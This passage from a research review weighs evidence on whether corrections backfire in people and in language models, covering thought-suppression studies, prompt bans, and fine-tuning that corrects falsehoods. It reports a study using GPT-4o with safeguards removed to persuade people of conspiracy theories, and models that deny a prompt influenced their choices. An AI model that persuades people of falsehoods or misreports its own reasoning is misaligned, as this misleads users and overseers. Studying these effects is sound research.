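
In the first version, a third of the people seem to have "backfired" even though nobody corrected them. In the second, 11% seem to have, even though the correction worked on everyone. The researcher can interpret each percentage only by comparing it with the other.

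The same example shows regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Without a correction, about 20 of the 30 people who first answered 4 will give a higher answer next time, and the group's average will rise to 5, because 4 was an unusually low answer for them. With the correction, this group's average stays at 4, while the average of those who first answered 6 falls by two points. The correction had the same effect on everyone, but a researcher who sorted people by their first answer might conclude that it was useless for doubters and doubly effective for believers.

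Real data look much like this. Ecker and colleagues counted how many people in the vaccine experiment had moved towards the myths immediately after reading their materials. In the control group, which read nothing about vaccines, 20% had done so, compared with 5% of those who read myths with facts.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues designed their study to measure this kind of noise. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 people, participants rated their belief in 21 false claims and 21 true ones from 0 to 10. The false claims covered topics from the causes of the gender pay gap to whether Marmite, a British yeast spread, is mostly meat. One group read a short correction after each false claim, and the other read none. Three weeks later, everyone rated the claims again. The researchers counted how many people raised their rating of a false claim by at least two points, to exclude the smallest changes.

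In the first experiment, averaged across the claims, 12.65% of participants who read corrections came to believe the falsehood more, compared with 24.03% of those who read none. The corrected group also had the lower rate in the second experiment. The rate in the corrected group was around a third for some claims, but it was not significantly higher than in the uncorrected group for any claim.

The researchers then asked why the backfire rate varied so much between claims. They measured each claim's reliability, meaning how closely people's first and second ratings agreed when they hadn't read a correction. Corrections appeared to backfire more often for less reliable claims. The correlation was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second, so differences in reliability accounted for 37% and 53% of the variation in backfire rates. The corrections can't have produced the reliability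 figures, which came from the uncorrected group.

The importance people gave a claim did not predict its backfire rate. Strong belief did not predict it either, although the worldview version implies that it should. In the second experiment, the claims people believed least at the start appeared to backfire most, as regression to the mean would predict. Unfamiliar claims also had higher rates, but people's ratings of them were unreliable too. People may answer at random about things they have never considered, such as what is in Marmite. With only 21 claims, the study couldn't properly separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of unreliable ratings.

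Such a rate can easily mislead, and *When Truth Misleads* (Müller and Holzinger, 2026) is an example. The paper argues that fact-checks harden false beliefs when the reader and the source have different ideas about whom to trust. The researchers gave each of 45 Austrian university students a score, called an epistemic phase, based on their trust in institutions and science. Some students read conventional fact-checks of three claims, some read an analysis meant to suit people with different outlooks, and some read nothing. The researchers report that beliefs moved away from the truth in 39.3% of cases after a fact-check and call this the backfire rate.

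The rate was 25.9% among students who read nothing. Even if every answer came from a different person, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight, and each student actually rated up to three claims. The average changes in the three groups did not differ significantly. Two of the three claims were true, so for those claims, moving away from the truth meant doubting a fact that the fact-check supported. On the one false claim, about the health effects of 5G phone networks, students who read the fact-check moved towards the truth by an average of 1.00 point on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.32 for those who read nothing.

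Belief in a true claim about mRNA vaccines and DNA fell by 1.42 points among students who saw the fact-check and by only 0.20 among those who didn't. The fact-check may have done real harm, perhaps by confusing people or raising a worry they hadn't had, but with about 20 students in each group, the result needs repeating. It also fits poorly with the theory, which predicts the most harm among students who distrust institutions. The fact-checks did worse among students who trust institutions, though only five students in the whole study were in the distrustful group.

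### Denials of claims that nobody had heard

A correction might be riskier when people have not already heard the falsehood. Someone who hears that a neighbour was not arrested for theft may wonder why anyone mentioned it. Autry and Duarte (2021) tested this in *Correcting the unknown*, using stories with minor details. Some participants read that a character saw a blue car and then that the car was not blue, some read only the denial, and some read neither. In the first experiment, which used one story, people who read only the denial relied on the false detail more than people who read neither. In the second, which used six stories, the difference was not statistically significant.

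Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, suspected that the denials had seemed odd. A writer who says a table was "not square" when nobody has mentioned a table invites the reader to look for a reason. They wrote news reports with natural-sounding denials about the cause of an event. In one, a football club leaves its star player out of an important match, and the chairman says a failed drug test was not the reason. Some participants had read earlier in the report that the player had failed a test, while others met the idea only in the denial.

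In the first experiment, 276 people answered open questions about the reports, such as what would make a good headline. Those who read only a denial did not mention the false cause significantly more often than those who had read nothing about it. The second experiment, with 604 people, used rating scales. A denial on its own lowered participants' reliance on the false cause when they answered straight away, but made no difference after a week.

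Prike and colleagues did find a backfire effect in their third experiment, which used denials that readers were likely to doubt. In one, a city spokesperson said that the cost of building a sports arena had not caused the city's budget deficit. In written answers, people blamed the false cause more often after reading these denials than after reading no denial. One participant reasoned that since officials said it was not the arena, it probably was. But the same people showed no such effect on the rating scales.

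The written answers may exaggerate the effect. People who have never read about an arena almost never mention one, so their score is close to zero and a denial can only raise it. It is also reasonable to doubt a self-serving denial, because a claim that officials take the trouble to reject may well be more likely to be true than one nobody has raised. This is an inference from the speaker's motives and has little to do with the worldview or familiarity versions of the effect.

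In the first experiment of the 2020 study by Ecker and colleagues, people who saw a fact-check of an unfamiliar claim relied on the claim slightly more a week later than people who had seen neither the fact-check nor the claim. Prike and colleagues report that two follow-up experiments did not find the effect again. Denials of unfamiliar claims are therefore a possible exception, but the evidence is weak and mostly limited to denials that people have reason to distrust.

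### When a warning makes other claims more believable

These studies all tested whether people believe the corrected claim more, but a correction can also change what people think of *other* claims. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand showed news headlines to 5,271 people. For some participants, a number of the false headlines had a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. The warnings modestly lowered belief in those headlines, but participants who saw warnings rated the *unmarked* headlines as more accurate than did people who saw no warnings.

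The likely reason is that when some headlines have warnings, readers assume that fact-checkers have looked at the rest and found nothing wrong. On a page with no warnings, an unmarked headline gives them no reason to assume this. In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, the effect extended to which headlines people would consider sharing. It disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, which made it clear that nobody had checked the unmarked ones.

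Not every study has found the effect. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton et al., 2020) tested labels reading "Disputed" and "Rated false". The labels reduced belief in the headlines that carried them but did not affect how accurate people thought the unlabelled ones were. A general warning about misleading stories made people doubt true headlines as well as false ones.

This is the closest human parallel to a correction that strengthens a falsehood elsewhere, but the parallel is loose. The warnings made people more willing to believe other claims, some of them false, but not the corrected claims. A study of only the headlines with warnings would have shown the warnings working but missed this side effect.

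Teaching people about misinformation in general can also have side effects. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026) tested short videos that teach viewers to spot manipulative techniques. Among other adverse effects, viewers became worse at judging non-manipulative content and more willing to share some manipulative content. These effects were typically small and depended on the context.

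Side effects on other beliefs can also be helpful. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. In the first study, which used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points. Belief in other conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed shifted in the same direction, so debunking one theory made people a little more sceptical of the rest. This is the opposite of what happened with the unmarked headlines, although the analysis was exploratory.

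The people whom the chatbot had persuaded to believe more strongly then learned that it had misled them, and had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In a second study, which used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below the starting level. One participant in that study began 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour, rose to 99% after the first conversation, and finished at 10%.

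The correction more than undid the increase, and there was no sign of backfire on average. The false arguments may still have had some lasting effect. People who heard only the case against their theory ended about 12 points below their starting level, roughly twice as far below it as people whom the chatbot first misled and then corrected. But the two groups had different conversations, so the false arguments may not explain the whole gap. A better comparison would give the same corrective conversation to people who hadn't been misled, and would ask both groups again some weeks later.

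## Does being told to disregard an idea make it stronger?

Correcting a claim means telling people it is false, while telling them to disregard an idea means asking them to keep it out of their thinking. People can usually do this for a few minutes, but they do worse when another task takes up their attention. The thought may also rebound, coming back slightly more often afterwards. A prompt that forbids a language model from using a word normally has to name the word, which could by itself explain most of the apparent rebound in models.

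### The white bear

Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987), in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, asked 34 students in Texas to sit alone and say whatever came to mind into a tape recorder. For five minutes, half of them had to try not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they mentioned or thought of one. For the next five minutes, they had to try to think of a white bear, ringing the bell as before. The other half did the tasks in the opposite order.

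Trying not to think of the bear partly worked. On average, students reported it 6.8 times in five minutes while avoiding it and 19.2 times while trying to think of it. But students who had first avoided the bear reported it 22.1 times once they were free to think of it, compared with 16.4 times for students who thought of it from the start. Psychologists use "rebound" only for this later effect and call an increase during the attempt itself "immediate enhancement".

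The researchers proposed that people avoid a thought by turning to whatever is nearby, such as a light switch, and that each distraction becomes weakly linked to the bear and later serves as a reminder of it. In a second experiment, they told some students to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind, which should create fewer reminders. These students later reported thinking of the bear 21.0 times, compared with 34.1 after ordinary suppression and 15.5 with no earlier suppression.

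The second experiment fits the explanation, but the students in the ordinary suppression group had also reported the bear more often while trying not to think about it, so they may have been more inclined to ring the bell. Both experiments compared one group's second five minutes with another group's first five, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison.

### What mental load changes

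In 1994 Wegner proposed ironic process theory, in which suppressing a thought involves two mental processes: an effortful search for other things to think about and an automatic check for the unwanted thought. A dieter trying not to think about food can keep finding distractions with no other mental task to do. If the dieter also has to remember a long number, the search falters while the check continues, and food comes to mind more easily.

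Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) tested this theory in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies. People who were suppressing a thought had it much less than the comparison groups, by 1.38 standard deviations, when they had no extra task. When they were also given one, such as memorising digits or working under time pressure, they had the thought more than the comparison groups, by 0.34 standard deviations.

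After suppression ended, people had the thought 0.19 standard deviations more often. This rebound was indistinguishable from zero after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Only three of the 41 results for this period came from studies with an extra task, too few to show whether such a task changes the rebound.

Under load, people trying to avoid a thought had it more than the comparison groups, whom researchers had told to *concentrate* on it. But load also makes concentrating harder, so part of the gap may come from the comparison groups thinking of the target less. A group free to think about anything would show whether suppression raised the thought above its ordinary level, but Wang and colleagues excluded such comparisons. Most of the studies with an extra task also measured thoughts indirectly, for example through reaction times, while the only one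 that found no increase relied on people's own reports. This makes it hard to separate the effect of load from that of the measure.

An earlier meta-analysis by Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001) found a small to moderate rebound after suppression. Purdon (2020), in *Thought Suppression*, warns that people treat the effect as established even though the results are inconsistent and depend heavily on how researchers run the experiments.

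Thinking of something more often is also different from believing it. A student can think of a white bear 20 times without believing one is in the room. However, Wang and colleagues cite a 1993 conference paper on belief, in which people trying to resist an advertisement ended up with more faith in the product than people trying to believe in it. Wegner and colleagues cite a study in which evidence kept some of its influence on jurors after they were told to disregard it, but that doesn't show that the instruction made the influence stronger.

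### Forbidding a word in a prompt

Language models tend to repeat words that appear in the prompt, so telling a model "Do not mention sheep" could make it more likely to write "sheep" simply because the instruction contains the word.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for a rebound in nine models with downloadable weights, from GPT-2 Small to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Their dataset, ReboundBench, has 5,000 prompts built from a template. A typical prompt asks for a piece about farm animals, forbids the word "sheep" and continues with distractor text about cows and pigs. Distractors are up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Semantic distractors stay on the topic without using the forbidden word, syntactic ones are grammatical but nearly empty of content, and repetitive ones restate the surrounding text. The researchers then measured the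 probability that the forbidden word would come immediately after the distractor.

They defined two scores. The suppression score compares the prompt containing the ban with a neutral prompt that has a distractor of the same length, L:

S(L) = average of [log p(word | neutral prompt) − log p(word | prompt with ban)]

A negative score counts as a rebound. The surprisal difference compares the same kind of prompt at different distractor lengths, where ℓ runs from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest:

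Δs(ℓ) = log₂ p(word | ban, length ℓ) − average log₂ p(word | ban, ℓ ≥ 0.95)

Here a positive score counts as a rebound. Scores are in bits, and each extra bit means the word is twice as likely. Some invented probabilities show what the two scores measure.

| Prompt about farm animals | Probability that "sheep" comes next |
|---|---|
| No instruction about sheep | 0.5% |
| "Do not mention sheep" | 2% |
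| "Do not mention sheep", then a very long distractor | 0.125% |
| "You may mention sheep" | 8% |

Both scores would indicate a rebound. The ban makes "sheep" four times as likely as with no instruction, so the suppression score is negative. The word is also 16 times as likely just after the ban as after the long distractor, a surprisal difference of 4 bits. Yet the ban works, because "sheep" is only a quarter as likely with the ban as when the prompt names the word and permits it.

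ReboundBench has no prompt like the one in the last row. Its neutral prompt omits the whole instruction, including the forbidden word, so the suppression score mixes the effect of naming the word with the effect of forbidding it. The surprisal difference uses only prompts with the ban. It assumes that the ban has largely worn off by the end of the longest distractors, but the model has seen the word only in the ban, so any effect of naming it has had just as long to fade.

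The detailed results use the surprisal difference. Eight of the nine models showed a rebound, which was generally strongest with semantic distractors and weakest with repetition. In all eight, the rebound fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of distractor lengths, although the paper's abstract describes it as intensifying with longer distractors. We would expect this decline if models favour recently used words, whether or not those words are banned. It doesn't fit well with mental load in people, where more distraction should make the forbidden thought more likely.

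GPT-OSS-20B was the exception, with little rebound after semantic or syntactic distractors and a negative score with repetition. Size can't be the reason, since the equally large GPT-NeoX-20B had one of the strongest effects. Mann and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B's training data or design might explain the difference. Several of the other models, including GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-2 Small, predate routine training to follow instructions, so their failure to follow a ban is unsurprising. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct had such training and also showed the effect.

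The researchers then switched off that model's attention heads one at a time. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to the current position. Typically, 15 to 20 of the more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound, while some others made the forbidden word less likely. These results help locate the effect inside the model, but heads that copy any recently named word could produce the same pattern.

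### Internal traces of a forbidden concept

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, came closer to separating the effect of naming an idea from the effect of forbidding it. They wrote 136 requests, such as one to describe an arctic environment, and gave Llama-3.1-8B five versions of each. One version didn't mention white bears. The other four asked the model to include them, told it not to mention them, forbade any allusion to a large white arctic mammal, or banned something unrelated, such as flowers. The study covered 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm.

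The researchers used probes to look for traces of each concept inside the model. A probe is a simple classifier trained to distinguish the model's internal activity on text about a concept from its activity on similar text without it. Probe scores run from 0 to 1. In layer 12 of 32, the average score was 0.90 for prompts requesting the concept, 0.83 for prompts forbidding it and 0.14 for prompts that left it out. Averaged across layers, the score was 0.77 for a request, 0.55 for the ban that described a concept without naming it and 0.14 when the concept was absent. The scores fell in the same order in two other models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT.

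The gap between 0.83 and 0.14 shows that a forbidden concept leaves a strong trace. It doesn't show a rebound, because the prompt that scored 0.14 never raised the subject. If forbidding a concept strengthened it, the ban should score higher than a prompt that names the concept without forbidding it. Ramnauth and Scassellati make this point and describe their main result as persistence. A model may also need to keep track of a forbidden word to avoid it.

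The order reversed in a few places. In layer 4, the ban scored 0.88 and the request 0.87. When the researchers looked only at the last token of the prompt, the gap in layer 3 was much larger, with 0.67 for the ban and 0.37 for the request. The wording may explain the larger gap. In their example prompts, the ban ends with "white bear" and the request ends with "in the description", so only the ban's last token is part of the concept's name.

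Even the request is not an ideal comparison, because it gives the model a reason to keep the concept active, much like the instruction to concentrate in studies of people. Comparing the ban with a neutral mention, such as "a previous writer included a white bear", would show more clearly what the ban adds.

The study also measured how close the model's texts were in meaning to the forbidden concept. Texts written under a ban were slightly closer, by 0.012, than texts whose prompts never raised the concept. Asking for the concept raised similarity by 0.120, ten times as much. Texts written under an unrelated ban (on flowers, for example, when the concept was white bears) were closer to the concept than texts written under a ban on the concept itself.

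However, the researchers had removed texts that broke the ban, which lowers the score for the forbidden concept. This may also explain why they report no explicit mentions under a ban. They analysed 375 texts written under a ban and 408 from prompts without the concept. If all 33 missing texts mentioned the forbidden concept, the true rate of mentions under a ban was about 8%, close to the 10% for prompts that never raised it.

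### Telling a model to correct false information

An instruction can also tell a model to correct a falsehood instead of avoiding it. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models mathematics questions accompanied by false equations, as if a user had made a mistake. They scored each model on questions it had answered correctly without the equations, then repeated the test with an instruction to correct any errors. Both tests included the same false equations, so mentioning the falsehood can't by itself explain any difference between their results.

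The instruction helped five of the models, although the gain was sometimes tiny. Llama-3.2-90B improved from 56.7% to 69.1%. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, got worse. It scored 71.7% without false equations, 40.7% with them, and 26.8% when it was also instructed to correct them.

Feng and colleagues call this a backfire effect, but the small model's answers suggest that it tried to correct the errors and usually failed. In a separate sample, the instruction raised the share of answers with an attempted correction from 2.25% to 51.5%, and the share with a wrong correction from 1% to 47.75%. In the wrong corrections, the model either left some of the errors in place or introduced new ones. When the researchers wrote a valid correction into the model's first reasoning step, its accuracy rose by about 14% in relative terms.

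The drop therefore shows that the instruction harmed the model's mathematics, but not that the original false equations gained influence. Across the eight models, the instruction reduced the share of answers that followed the false equations from 41.75% to 31%. Some of the harm might occur even without false equations, since the same instruction lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on unaltered questions from 98.0% to 96.1%.

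### Pushing the answer in both directions

Testing an instruction in only one direction can hide its effect. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two options, then asked again with a push towards one option and with a matching push towards the other. In one case, DeepSeek had to save either five young people or six old people. Without a push, it tended to save the larger group. When pushed towards the young, it saved them in five of eight answers, which looks like compliance. But when pushed towards the old, it still saved the young in six of eight. With so few answers, this only illustrates how a model can shift the same way whichever option the prompt favours.

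The full study tested five families of models on three sets of questions. On average, a push moved choices by 15.0 percentage points in the life-saving dilemmas, 17.7 points in questions about social stereotypes and 12.3 points in everyday moral dilemmas. Repeating the same prompt without a push moved them by no more than 2.5 points. Of the statistically significant shifts, 17.7% in the life-saving dilemmas, 10.5% in the stereotype questions and 0.2% in the everyday dilemmas went against the push. These shares varied widely between models. When GPT-5.2 answered without a reasoning stage, about three-quarters of its significant shifts in the first two sets went against the push.

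These reversals are better evidence of backfire than the ReboundBench scores, because repeating an option's name should make a model more likely to choose it, not less. When models reversed, their written reasoning often included remarks about fairness or discrimination, so they may have treated the push as a sign of bias and leaned the other way, much as people distrust self-serving denials. The models rarely acknowledged this. When the researchers asked afterwards, the model identified the push but denied that it had any effect in 78% of the significant reversals. But the experiment tested moral choices, so it can't show whether telling a model to disregard a factual claim makes the model rely on that claim more.

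The same design could test that. A researcher could tell the model that the 450 °F figure for cakes is right, that it is wrong, or that someone once wrote it down, or not mention it at all, and then ask for an oven program. If the model used 450 °F more often after being told the figure was wrong than after the neutral mention, the denial itself would have backfired.

### From prompts to training

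An instruction stops working once it is gone from the prompt, so the students' later preoccupation with white bears has no equivalent in a new conversation. None of these prompt experiments included the nearest parallel, which would be to ban a word, lift the ban later in the same conversation and count how often the word then appears.

Training, by contrast, can have effects even when the forbidden idea is not in the prompt. Copying a word from the prompt could not explain a rebound in that case. Training a model to suppress an answer also has side effects, because it shifts probability to other answers. Results from prompts are also a poor guide to how well training will work. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the instruction to correct errors raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on questions with false equations only from 85.6% to 88.2%. After fine-tuning on 1,054 examples that began with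 a valid correction, the model scored 95.7% with the same instruction. However, that training taught the model to correct mistakes in a prompt and did not remove a false belief from its weights.

Prompt experiments are more directly useful for designing the tests that follow training, whichever comparison models a researcher chooses. They give another reason to leave the false figure out of the oven request, because a model might copy the number even from "ignore the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F".

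## Does a model that gives the corrected answer still act on the falsehood?

A corrected model can state the right fact and still make wrong decisions that depend on it. The best evidence comes from Tian and Rizoiu, who taught language models false capital cities, corrected some of them, and tested both their answers and their decisions. In the most striking result, correction restored nearly every answer, but the decisions became no better than guesses. The wrong decisions rarely followed from the false capital, so they don't show that the old belief had grown stronger.

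### A guessing game about capitals

The experiments use a game called Guess the Capital. A board has eight cards, each naming a city, and one of those cities is the capital of a given country. The model doesn't see the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule turns the answers into a choice of card, so the choice can change only if the answers do.

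Each city has its own pattern of seven correct answers, and any two patterns differ in exactly four places. The rule picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers, so it can still pick the right card after one mistake. This table shows three of the eight cards on an invented board for France.

| If the capital were | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
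| Paris (true) | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Berlin (false) | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rome | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Suppose a model has learned that the capital of France is Berlin. Only questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 distinguish Berlin from Paris. If the model gives Berlin's answer to three of them and answers the rest correctly, the rule picks Berlin. If it gives Berlin's answers to questions 1 and 2 but Paris's answers to the rest, its answers differ from those for Paris, Berlin and Rome by two each. The rule then breaks the tie by how strongly the model favoured each answer, and may pick Rome. A falsehood that affects only some answers can therefore cause a seemingly unrelated mistake.

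Tian and Rizoiu trained each model on short statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and trained a matching copy on the true capitals, with the statements in the same positions. Neither copy saw any text about the game. For the direct test, they gave the models the openings of five sentences about each country's capital and checked whether the true or the false city was the more likely continuation.

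### How far the false capitals affected choices

After 1,000 false statements per country, all eight models favoured the false capital in more than 95% of direct comparisons, but their choices in the game changed much less. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Model | False capital favoured in direct test, after false training | False city chosen in game, after true → false training | Right city chosen in game, after true → false training |
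|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
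| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The form of the question explains much of the gap. The falsehood was strong in sentences that resembled the training text and much weaker in questions about groups of cities. When the test compared all eight cities directly, the smallest model still favoured the false capital 94.5% of the time. On a single yes-or-no question that distinguished the two capitals, it chose the false side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27 to 29% for copies trained on the truth.

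Many of the new mistakes in the game were also choices of cities other than the false capital. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell by 26.4 percentage points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often, so counting only those choices would have missed most of the drop.

The direct test exaggerated the effect on these models' decisions, but it can also miss an effect. With half as much false training, Qwen2.5-0.5B still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, where a case is one country in one training run. On 26 boards for those countries, it chose the false city where the truthfully trained copy chose the right one. Two truthfully trained copies differed in this way on only about three boards.

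The direct test missed this because it records only which city is more probable. In the cases that passed, the true capital was nearly 100 million times as probable as the false one, averaged per token, before the false training. Afterward it was about 16% more probable. A corrected model could pass a direct test by a similarly small margin.

Whether a falsehood affects an answer can also depend on whether the model has to state it first. Tian and Rizoiu asked falsely trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B for facts about capitals, such as the currency used in the capital of Chile. One copy had learned that this capital was Berlin. It answered "Chilean peso" when it gave only the currency, but when it had to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then "euro". Across 231 questions, answers matched the false city 63 times when the model named the capital first and once when it didn't. Truthfully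 trained copies never gave such an answer. A model that gives only the currency may recall it from the country without using the capital, so its answer is a poor test of whether the false belief is still there.

### Correction restored the answers but not the decisions

Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on text in which they had replaced every true statement about 11 capitals with a false one that assigned the country another country's capital. They then corrected the model by training it on the true statements. They gave the same correction to a copy that had learned only the true capitals, and gave further copies of both models replay instead. They ran the experiment three times, each with a different set of countries.

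On the direct test, the models that had learned the false capitals favoured the true ones in 96.4 to 100% of comparisons after the correction. But in the game they chose the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Models that had never learned the falsehood scored 88.4% in the game after the same correction.

Before the correction, the falsely trained models scored between 81.1 and 93.5% in the game. The correction fixed their direct answers but made their decisions in the game much less accurate. Extra training alone doesn't explain the loss. Relative to replay, the correction reduced their accuracy by 67.3, 27.3 and 72.4 percentage points more than it reduced the truthfully trained models' accuracy in the three runs.

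The model's choices do not suggest that it was still acting on the false capitals while giving the corrected answers. It chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards (3%), while picking at random would have done so on about 103. On 696 boards, the model favoured the true capital in all five direct comparisons and still chose a wrong card.

The yes-or-no answers had become almost useless. The models answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0% of those where it wasn't. They also got only 39.1% right on questions that put the true and false capitals in the same group of four, where the right answer is the same whichever capital a model believes in. The corrected models that had never learned the falsehood got 86.1% of these right. The models had lost the ability to answer this kind of question, which is serious harm from a correction but not a rebound of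 the false belief.

Tian and Rizoiu don't identify the cause. Teaching a model 11 interlocking falsehoods and then reversing them may disturb weights that it also needs for questions about groups of cities. If so, the false training mattered because it damaged those weights, not because a false belief survived. The correction alone wouldn't explain the problem, since the same correction left the other models competent.

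Models also make bad decisions from correct facts when nobody has taught them anything false. For 32 to 64% of the wrong decisions that several systems made in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), the system correctly stated every relevant fact and the immediate goal when asked separately. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which a model moving through a grid correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose it anyway. A wrong decision after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the falsehood survives, unless the model's mistakes tend to be ones the falsehood would lead to.

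### A milder result and some failed comparisons

Correction did much less harm when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. In this second study, also with Qwen2.5-1.5B, corrected models favoured the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons, whether or not they had learned the falsehood. The falsely trained models' game accuracy fell from 88.8% to 82.7% after correction. They did better than the truthfully trained models in some comparisons and worse in others.

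Two other measures suggest that some influence remained. The true capital's median lead over the false one, on a logarithmic scale, was 4.5 to 5.1 in corrected models that had learned the falsehood and 12.9 to 16.8 in those that hadn't. When Tian and Rizoiu told the models to use the false capital, those that had learned it chose it on 125 of 165 boards, while the others chose it on 72. Both measures concern the false capital itself, so they are better evidence of remaining influence than the collapse in the first study.

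In the second study, replay unexpectedly made the models give the false city more often. After further training on geography statements that left out the affected countries, they gave it on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. The number rose in every run. Without a replay group, a developer could mistake a similar rise after a correction for a rebound.

However, the truthfully trained models were sometimes a poor basis for comparison. In the second study, three of the six copies that received correction or replay ended below 80% accuracy in the game, and a fourth scored exactly 80%. Before the replacement study, Tian and Rizoiu had screened three models on capitals, atomic numbers and American postal abbreviations. In six of the nine combinations, the truthfully trained models could not play well enough to begin. In two of the remaining three, some truthfully trained copies fell below the standard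 during the further training, including all three copies of Llama-3.1-8B after correction on capitals.

A version of Llama was one of the models that failed after training on true statements alone. In a separate test, it answered all 768 decision prompts by repeating one passage, apparently because it had overfitted to a small set of background documents.

Only the first study found a clear loss and had competent comparison models. It tested one small model on one kind of fact in three runs, and the 825 boards are repeated tests of the three corrected models. The result can't show how often corrections do this kind of damage, especially in much larger models.

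### A false number fades while the story remains

In January 2020, during Australia's bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported legal action, including cautions, against 183 people, and had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the false posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, with three runs of each. The experiment tested how a falsehood fades during training, not correction, because no model learned the false version and then the true one.

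The researchers asked each model how many people had been charged and compared the reply with thresholds of 50 and 100, both above the true figure of 24. Partway through training, the models that had read the false posts answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies. By the end they did so in only 3, but wrong decisions had risen from 78 to 86 of 96. Of the 22 replies that had given 183, 15 now gave 133, which is still above both thresholds.

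The models trained on neutral text also got worse, going from 55 to 68 wrong decisions, often because they too answered 133. The gap between the two groups shrank from 23 wrong decisions to 18, although the models that had read the false posts had less room to get worse, since 81% of their decisions were already wrong. The comparison gives no reason to think that the posts caused the rise in those models' wrong decisions, or that the falsehood gained influence as its exact form disappeared.

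The comparison at the end of training is more informative, when 86 of 96 decisions were wrong after the false posts, 68 after neutral text and 48 after the corrected posts. The false posts evidently still affected decisions, even though the models had almost stopped repeating the false number. But no final model gave the correct figure of 24, so even the corrected posts had not taught the fact reliably.

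The claim about arson also persisted in longer answers. When models trained on false posts were asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, 15 of their 36 answers included the claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the original figure of 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

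Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording of the posts separately to see which one produced the false claim. Passages about "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58.3% of answers with the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% with the wrong number, 183. Passages that described charges led to no such claims, even with the wrong number. A developer who corrected only the number would leave the false claim about arrests in place.

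Text can also pass on a falsehood without endorsing it. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four models write short articles from a mixture of true and false reports over five rounds. In one version, each round's articles became source material for the next, while the other version used outside reports instead. By the last round, reusing the articles had raised the share containing the complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points and lowered the share endorsing it by 8.33. An article that attributes a false date to an unnamed source may not endorse the date, but a model can still copy it in the next round. The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show what would remain in a model after a false belief was corrected.

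### Beliefs that remain in written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a correction that changes only the final answer may leave the falsehood in the reasoning. In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) taught a reasoning model facts about invented authors, along with reasoning that led to each answer, and then tried to make it unlearn the facts. Training against the final answers alone left much of the information in the reasoning. Training against the reasoning worked better, because it disrupted the steps that led to the answer.

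*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reports a similar gap. After one standard unlearning method, 19.7% of the model's written reasoning still revealed information that the researchers had tried to remove. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore counts unlearning as successful only if it removes the information from both the reasoning and the answer. These studies tested removing knowledge rather than replacing a falsehood with the truth.

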